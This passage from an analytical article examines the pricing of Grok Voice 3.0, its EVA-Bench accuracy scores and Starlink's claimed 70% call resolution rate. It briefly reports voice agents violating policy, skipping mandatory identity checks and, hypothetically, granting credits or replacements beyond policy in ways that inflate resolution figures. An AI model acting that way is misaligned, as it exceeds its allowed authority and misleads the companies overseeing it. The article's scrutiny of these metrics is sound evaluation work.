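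Even the comparison with OpenAI may not hold on a support call. LiveKit, which resells access to many voice models, listed these prices per minute in November:

| Model | LiveKit's price per minute | Five-minute call |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $0.0800 | 40 cents |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | $0.0676 | 34 cents |
| GPT-Live-1 | $0.0500 | 25 cents, plus backend |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, both versions | $0.0182 | 9 cents |

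LiveKit estimates that GPT-Realtime-2.1 is slightly cheaper than Grok, whereas Artificial Analysis found that it cost more than twice as much. LiveKit has to assume how much talking there is to turn token prices into a price per minute, so its estimate depends on that assumption. The equal price for both Gemini models also suggests that the estimate doesn't include the extra thinking.

The comparison with GPT-Live-1 depends on how much work the backend does. GPT-Live-1's voice charge for five minutes is 15 cents lower than Grok's, so OpenAI is cheaper whenever the backend costs less than that. Suppose that the backend handles four requests during the router call, reading 6,000 tokens of instructions and conversation each time and writing 400. With caching after the first request, OpenAI's prices give these totals:

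| Model | Voice | Backend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $0.40 | Included | $0.40 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | $0.25 | $0.17 | $0.42 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | $0.25 | $0.03 | $0.28 |

*Calculated example. Without caching, the Astra total would be $0.57 and the Sol total $0.31.*

Grok and the Astra version cost nearly the same in this example, and OpenAI would be cheaper for a simpler call. SpaceXSI could fairly claim that Grok costs less than some competitors of similar ability, but its claim is wrong about frontier models in general.

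A cascaded system can be even cheaper. At LiveKit's prices, a chain of speech recognition, GPT-6.1 Sol and speech synthesis can cost about 2.4 cents a minute, or 12 cents for the five-minute call. That's less than a third of Grok's price, which may be another reason companies still build support lines this way.

### The cost of a resolved call

A cheap agent saves little money if most customers still end up speaking to a person. OpenAI's cost guide recommends comparing the cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts.

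SpaceXSI says that Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day for Starlink and resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. If another company had the same call volume and resolution rate, paid the list price and averaged five minutes per call, Grok would cost it $8,000 a day (20,000 × $0.40), or $9,000 with phone numbers from SpaceXSI. Grok would resolve 14,000 of those calls, so the audio would cost about 57 cents per resolved call.

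This company would also need to ask for a higher limit on simultaneous calls. Its calls would total 100,000 minutes a day, or an average of 69 calls at once, but the standard limit is 10 per team.

The other 6,000 customers still need help from a person. ContactBabel's *The US Contact Center Decision Makers Guide* puts the average cost of an inbound call at $7.20. If *a* is the cost of the AI's part of the call, *r* the share it resolves and *h* the cost of a human-handled call, the average cost per call is

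*a* + (1 − *r*) × *h* = $0.40 + 0.3 × $7.20 = $2.56.

The total is $51,200 a day, of which $43,200 goes on human agents. Having people answer every call would cost $144,000 a day, so the company would save about 64%. Grok would pay for itself even if it resolved only 6% of calls, as long as the failed attempts didn't make the remaining calls longer.

They might well do so. Customers may have to explain everything again, and the calls that Grok can't resolve are probably harder than average to begin with. The result also depends on what the company pays its staff:

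| Assumptions | Average cost per call | Saving over humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% resolved, human call costs $7.20 | $2.56 | 64% |
| 70% resolved, AI part of the call lasts ten minutes | $2.96 | 59% |
| 70% resolved, remaining calls cost $10.80 each | $3.64 | 49% |
| 50% resolved, human call costs $7.20 | $4.00 | 44% |
| 70% resolved, human call costs $3.00 | $1.30 | 57% |

*The third row keeps $7.20 as the average for all calls when humans handle everything.*

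The $7.20 figure seems reasonable for the United States. ContactBabel's *The 2024 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2024) gives an average of $6.91 per call. Asmussen, writing for the phone software company CloudTalk, estimates that a seven-minute call costs about $2.40 in wages and two to three times as much, or $4.80 to $7.20, once overhead, software and idle time are added. ContactBabel's average is near the top of that range.

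These calculations exclude the cost of mistakes. If the agent sends a router to the wrong house, the call may count as resolved until the customer calls back, and by then the company has paid for two calls and the misdelivered router.

### Price against resolution rate

If a call handled by a person costs $7.20, each extra percentage point of calls that the AI resolves saves an average of 7.2 cents per call, or $1,440 a day for the company with 20,000 calls a day. This saving is a useful benchmark for judging price differences between models.

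Upgrading from Grok Voice 1.0 to 3.0 adds 15 cents to a five-minute call, which pays off if the share of calls resolved rises by at least 2.1 percentage points. On τ-Voice the increase was 19.5 points, so the company would probably save money despite the 60% price rise. Upgrading from 2.0 to 3.0 is an easier decision because the price is the same.

The comparison with Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is less clear. If Gemini were 27% cheaper on real calls too, it would save about 11 cents per call, which is worth as much as a 1.5-point increase in the resolution rate. Grok leads by three points on τ-Voice, but that lead may be chance, so either model could turn out cheaper overall.

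The standard Gemini 3.8 Live would save about 33 cents per call compared with Grok, judging by Artificial Analysis's cost figures. That is far too little to justify using it for difficult calls, where its resolution rate was 41.5 points lower than Grok's. But it did almost as well as Grok on the Arena's simpler tasks, so a dental clinic might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

The price of AI support may not stay this low. The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted in January that the cost per resolution would exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centers to become more expensive, AI companies to stop subsidizing growth, and businesses to give AI agents more complicated work. Gartner's forecast also includes the cost of skilled staff, so it isn't directly comparable to Grok's 57 cents. SpaceXSI would have to raise its price from 8 cents a minute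 to 42 cents for the audio charge alone to reach $3 per resolved call, assuming five-minute calls and a 70% resolution rate.

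## Results from enterprise tests and Starlink's call center

How much a company saves with Grok Voice depends mainly on how many calls the agent resolves without a person. SpaceXSI says that Grok resolves roughly 70% of the calls to Starlink, which has the same parent company. It also says that version 3.0 scored 74% for accuracy on EVA-Bench, a voice agent test made by the business software company ServiceNow.

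The two percentages are close but measure different things. An agent passes an EVA-Bench call on accuracy only if it leaves exactly the right records and sticks to the facts and the policy. A Starlink call may count as resolved simply because no employee joined it.

### How EVA-Bench scores a call

EVA-Bench has 213 scenarios: 50 for an airline, 80 for a company's IT help desk and 83 for a healthcare human resources department. According to ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (2026), some callers have up to four requests, and some want things the agent can't give them. Others try to skip troubleshooting steps, misstate how urgent their problem is or access records they have no right to see.

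As in τ-Voice, an AI program plays the caller. Its instructions cover what to ask for, when to push back and whether to accept alternatives such as a standby seat. The caller stays on the line until the agent gives proof of a completed action, such as a confirmation number.

Two AI judges then check the caller, one for departures from the instructions and the other for speech that doesn't match the intended words. If either finds a fault, the system discards the call and runs it again, which happened to 12% of the calls in a check of four voice agents. τ-Voice 1.0 had no such safeguard.

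Each call gets one verdict on accuracy and another on the caller's experience. Both depend on three checks, and the agent has to pass all three. This is how an agent could fail each of them in the router call:

| Verdict | Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Task completion | The agent orders two routers |
| Accuracy | Faithfulness | The agent invents a delivery fee |
| Accuracy | Speech fidelity | The agent reads out the wrong order number |
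| Experience | Turn-taking | The agent talks over the customer |
| Experience | Conversation progression | The agent asks for the account number again |
| Experience | Conciseness | The agent lists eight troubleshooting steps at once |

On scales from 0 to 1, the agent needs a perfect score for task completion and at least 0.95 for speech fidelity, 0.8 for turn-taking and 0.5 for each of the other measures.

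The faithfulness check makes accuracy much harder to achieve than completion. In *EVA-Bench*'s May results, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of the tasks but passed the accuracy test in only 47% of calls, mostly because it strayed from the policy or the facts. Grok Voice 3.0's 74% is an accuracy score, so it is considerably better than a 74% completion rate.

### From third place to first

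Grok Voice 1.0 was already near the top of the leaderboard in July. These were the leading results on 23 July 2026, according to ServiceNow's *NOWAI-Bench*:

| Place | Accuracy | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ElevenLabs cascade with GPT-5.4, 67% | ElevenLabs cascade with Claude Haiku 4.5, 82% |
| 2 | Another cascade with GPT-5.4, 60% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 59% |
| 3 | Grok Voice 1.0, 59% | Grok Voice 1.0, 57% |

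Cascades had improved greatly since May, when none passed the experience measure in more than 27% of calls, so buyers can no longer assume that a speech-to-speech model has better timing than a cascade.

Version 3.0 scored 74% accuracy, 15 points higher than version 1.0. Version 1.0's July score had a margin of error of about five points. If version 3.0 has the same margin, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about seven points, so the improvement is very likely real. Version 3.0 also scored seven points higher than July's leader, but that difference is borderline.

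The model that led in July may not have been the strongest rival by October. Riley reports that Grok led on accuracy and that no model did better on accuracy and experience combined. Neither Riley nor 杨 gives any other model's score, so GPT-Live-1 may have been one point behind or may not have been tested.

Neither report identifies who ran the test. ServiceNow maintains the leaderboard, but it also publishes the code and scenarios, so SpaceXSI could have run the test itself. Nitin Aggarwal, a senior director of product management at ServiceNow, praised the model's "top accuracy", which suggests that ServiceNow accepts the result. He also advised the benchmark's researchers on what businesses need, so the praise comes from someone close to the test.

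If SpaceXSI's "new record" for support calls came from EVA-Bench, the description is loose, because only the 50 airline scenarios involve customers in the usual sense. In most of the other scenarios, employees call their own company's IT or human resources department.

### What 74% means for a caller

A call can be accurate but unpleasant. Grok Voice 1.0's scores of 59% and 57% add up to 116%, so at least 16% of calls must have passed on both measures. The share could be as high as 57%, depending on how many of the accurate calls were also pleasant. A company would want to know this share for version 3.0, because a customer who gets the right router after an unpleasant call may still cancel.

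An average pass rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. ServiceNow runs each scenario five times and estimates how likely an agent is to pass all five. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 47% of calls on average and 71% of scenarios at least once, but its estimated chance of passing all five runs of a scenario was 28%.

Grok's 74% average could mean that it always passes about three-quarters of the scenarios and always fails the rest. It could also mean that it has a 74% chance of passing any scenario, and would pass all five runs of one only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The first kind of agent is easier to manage, since a company can send the calls the agent can't handle straight to a person.

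The main scores come from calls with clean audio. Combining a French accent with coffee-shop noise cut task completion by an average of 19 points for cascades but by no more than five for speech-to-speech models. That is encouraging for speech-to-speech systems like Grok, although Grok wasn't one of the three tested. In τ-Voice, an older Grok model lost 18 points on accented calls, so results from one French voice aren't enough to show that Grok handles accents well.

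The simulated callers don't systematically interrupt, so an agent that ignores interruptions such as "no, nine" would rarely lose points for it. The tools are also simulated, as in τ-Voice.

GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios and worked out the correct final records. Human reviewers checked both, and the researchers removed faulty scenarios after testing three text models on them. The scenarios might still be slightly easier for agents built on GPT-5.4, in which case Grok did slightly better relative to those agents than its score indicates.

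The results may not carry over to other languages. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) presented a version of the benchmark in other languages on 2 December. *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that six systems lost an average of 17 points of accuracy compared with English. The loss was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. If Grok lost 17 points, its accuracy would fall from 74% to 57%, but its loss could be much smaller or larger.

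### Starlink's phone line

Starlink began using Grok to answer its phones in April 2026. The agent introduces itself as an AI and takes the place of a keypad menu, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026). Starlink had previously relied on online tickets and offered little direct contact, so it has no obvious earlier phone service to compare with Grok. Some current callers would previously have sent a message or given up.

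Many of the callers are older people in rural areas who prefer the phone, according to xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026). When a customer's equipment fails, the agent runs diagnostics, looks up the replacement options, confirms the address on file and ships a new unit. The same agent answers billing questions and sells new subscriptions. To make a sale, it helps the caller choose between a home plan and a travel plan, looks up the address and completes the order.

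In April the agent could also grant service credits. By October, the tasks 杨 said one agent could do included checking a customer's identity and issuing refunds. An agent with these powers can finish calls that a simpler one would have to transfer, but it could also give away money or equipment without an employee noticing.

### Two sets of numbers

The company's August account gives conflicting call figures. Near the top of the page, in large type, it lists 15,000 calls on a weekday and 60% "voice containment", the share of calls that end without a transfer to a person. The text below gives about 20,000 weekday calls and containment of around 70%. xAI doesn't explain either difference.

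On a weekday, Grok would finish 9,000 calls alone under the lower figures (15,000 × 0.60) and 14,000 under the higher ones (20,000 × 0.70). If 60% is right, employees take 40% of calls instead of 30%. At $7.20 per call handled by a person, that adds 72 cents to the average cost per call.

A few days later, the company posted a third version on X, saying that Starlink used Grok "to resolve over 15,000" support and sales calls a day. If Grok answers 20,000 calls a day, this would be a resolution rate of at least 75%. More likely, the company was using "resolve" loosely for every call Grok answers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026) treated the number as proof that the model can replace a human call center, but its only source was the post.

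The figure of 20,000 calls a day also applies only to weekdays. Starlink gets about 10,000 on each weekend day, which makes roughly 120,000 a week, or an average of 17,000 a day.

Sales calls seem to make up about one call in ten. The company reports about 3,000 orders a week and says roughly a quarter of sales calls end in a purchase, which implies about 12,000 sales calls a week. The true share may be lower, because the post on X counted orders from chat as well as calls.

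### A resolution rate that hasn't moved

If the benchmarks predict performance on real calls, Starlink's resolution rate should have risen with each version. These are the company's figures beside each version's τ-Voice score:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Resolved without a person | Sales calls ending in a purchase | τ-Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 1.0 | 70% | 20% | 52.1% |
| Announcement of 2.0 | 2.0 | "Significant increase" | "Significant increase" | 56.5% |
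| 19 August | Probably 2.0 | 60% or about 70% | About 25% | 56.5% |
| 14 October | 3.0 | About 70% | About 25% | 71.6% |

The τ-Voice score rose by almost 20 points in six months, while the reported resolution rate stayed at 70%.

Timing is probably part of the explanation. SpaceXSI published the October figure on the day it released version 3.0, so most of the calls behind it must have gone to an earlier model, unless Starlink had been testing the new one for some time. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about Grok Voice 3.0, even though the company used it to promote that version. Starlink's rate could be better by now.

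xAI reported a significant increase in containment when it compared version 2.0 with version 1.0 in an A/B test, which should have pushed the rate above April's 70%. Timing doesn't explain the increase, because in an A/B test some callers get one version and others get the other over the same period. If the company assigns callers at random, this is the best way to compare two models, because both get the same mix of problems.

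The increase may have been tiny. If Starlink split one weekday's 20,000 calls evenly between the versions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0065, or 0.65 percentage points.

A gap of 1.3 points would then be statistically significant after one day, and a gap of about half a point would be after a week. A rise from 70% to 71% could be statistically significant and still round to "about 70%". If xAI used "significant" to mean large, its other figures are inconsistent with that.

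The mix of calls may also have changed. If Grok resolves 90% of simple calls, such as billing questions, and 40% of hard ones, such as intermittent faults, its overall rate is 70% when 60% of calls are simple. If only 40% are simple, the rate falls to 60%, even though Grok is no worse at either kind. A better model could also stay at 70% because its callers bring harder problems, perhaps after Starlink moves simple questions to its app.

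The rate may also have an upper limit that has little to do with the model. Some callers will always ask for a person, and some requests need an approval that Starlink doesn't let the agent give. If these make up a quarter of all calls, better reasoning can't raise the rate above 75%.

The share of sales calls that ended in a purchase rose from one in five to about one in four. On 12,000 sales calls a week, that would mean about 600 more orders. The A/B test is evidence that version 2.0 caused some of the increase, though promotions and prices also affect whether people buy. Purchases are easier to count than solved problems because each one leaves an order and a payment.

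### What counts as resolved

In April, xAI called its 70% a "resolution rate" and described it as the share of support inquiries that Grok resolved with no human in the loop. In August it used the term "containment" for about the same figure. The company may be measuring one thing under two names, but a call can end without an employee and leave the customer no better off:

| How the router call ends | Employee on the call? | Problem solved? |
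|---|---|---|
| Grok ships a router to the right address | No | Yes |
| The customer loses patience and hangs up | No | No |
| The customer books a callback from an employee | No | Not yet |
| A restart works, but the router dies again the next day | No | No |
| Grok can't confirm who the customer is and ends the call | No | No |
| Grok transfers the customer, and an employee ships the router | Yes | Yes |

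Every call here except the transfer would normally count as contained. Callers to the Starlink line can schedule a callback from a human agent, according to *How to Contact Starlink Customer Service*. In its account of the line, xAI doesn't explain how it counts callbacks or whether it excludes callers who hang up in the first few seconds.

Repeat calls can inflate the rate further. Suppose a customer calls three times about the same dead router. Grok ends the first two calls without fixing the problem and transfers the third to an employee, who fixes it. Grok has contained two of the three calls, or 67%, but counting customers instead of calls would give it a resolution rate of zero.

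A more useful measure would be the share of customers who get what they need from Grok and don't contact Starlink again about the same problem within, say, a week. Starlink could check this against its own records, since its diagnostics should show any equipment fault that continues after the call.

### Refunds and identity checks

Some mistakes raise the resolution rate. If Grok gives a customer a $60 credit when the policy allows $20, the customer is happy, the call ends quickly and nobody calls back. An agent that approved every request would probably have a high resolution rate. Starlink would need to audit a sample of credits and replacements to learn how often this happens.

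Simulated tests suggest that the risk is real. In the May EVA-Bench results, the share of conversations in which judges found policy violations was about 25 percentage points higher, on average, for speech-to-speech models than for other systems. The researchers caution that some of the other systems often failed before they could break a policy. Grok wasn't among the models tested, and version 3.0's high accuracy score suggests that it follows policies better than those models did.

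An agent that checks identity too strictly locks out real customers, who may give up and have their calls counted as "contained". Lax checks may let a stranger order equipment to a new address, and the call would look like a success until the real customer saw the bill. In its own benchmark, Salesforce found that AI agents often skipped mandatory verification steps, especially in financial tasks. Performance also fell by 10–15% on tasks that needed four or more tool calls, and the router call needs at least four.

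A company thinking of buying Grok Voice should therefore ask for more than the resolution rate: how many customers call back, how many hang up, how often audits find a wrong credit or replacement, and how often identity checks are wrong. SpaceXSI's published accounts of the Starlink line include none of these additional figures.

### When the customer and the vendor are the same company

The favorable review in xAI's August account comes from Jeff Honeywell, Starlink's director of customer experience. He works for SpaceX, which owns the product. Starlink's managers would find it more awkward than an outside customer would to publish disappointing results or switch to OpenAI.

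Starlink also helped develop the first version of the model. Its agent has had attention from Grok's developers, and the 28 tools it had in April gave it unusually wide access to Starlink's systems. Another internet provider's agent would start with less of both, so its resolution rate might well be lower in the first few months, even with the same model and similar callers.

Despite this arrangement, the deployment is good evidence that Grok Voice can run a large support line. SpaceX pays for any routers that Grok sends out by mistake and loses any subscribers Grok drives away. It has also kept the agent on a busy public line for more than six months, which it would be unlikely to do if most calls went badly. The deployment is much weaker evidence that Grok solves 70% of callers' problems.

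According to Riley, Tesla cars account for millions of Grok Voice conversations a day. Even if the number is only two million, Starlink's 20,000 calls would equal just 1% of it. But the Tesla conversations provide little evidence about customer support. A driver who asks for the next appointment can see at once whether the answer is right and ask again if it isn't, and the number of conversations doesn't show how many requests succeeded.

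xAI has also published customer stories about Vapi, which sells software for building voice agents, and the delivery service Gopuff. Their subjects are the voices that Vapi offers and an agent that helps people shop, so neither is a close match for a technical support line. The 70% figure itself rests on the company's word, and both Riley and 杨 took it from the company.

A business could collect better evidence by randomly sending half of its calls to Grok and half to its current agent, then counting the customers who don't need to get in touch again within a week. If about 70% of calls succeed, the business would need roughly 1,300 calls on each side for a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. A support line with 300 calls a day would receive enough calls in nine days, then need another week to see who gets in touch again.
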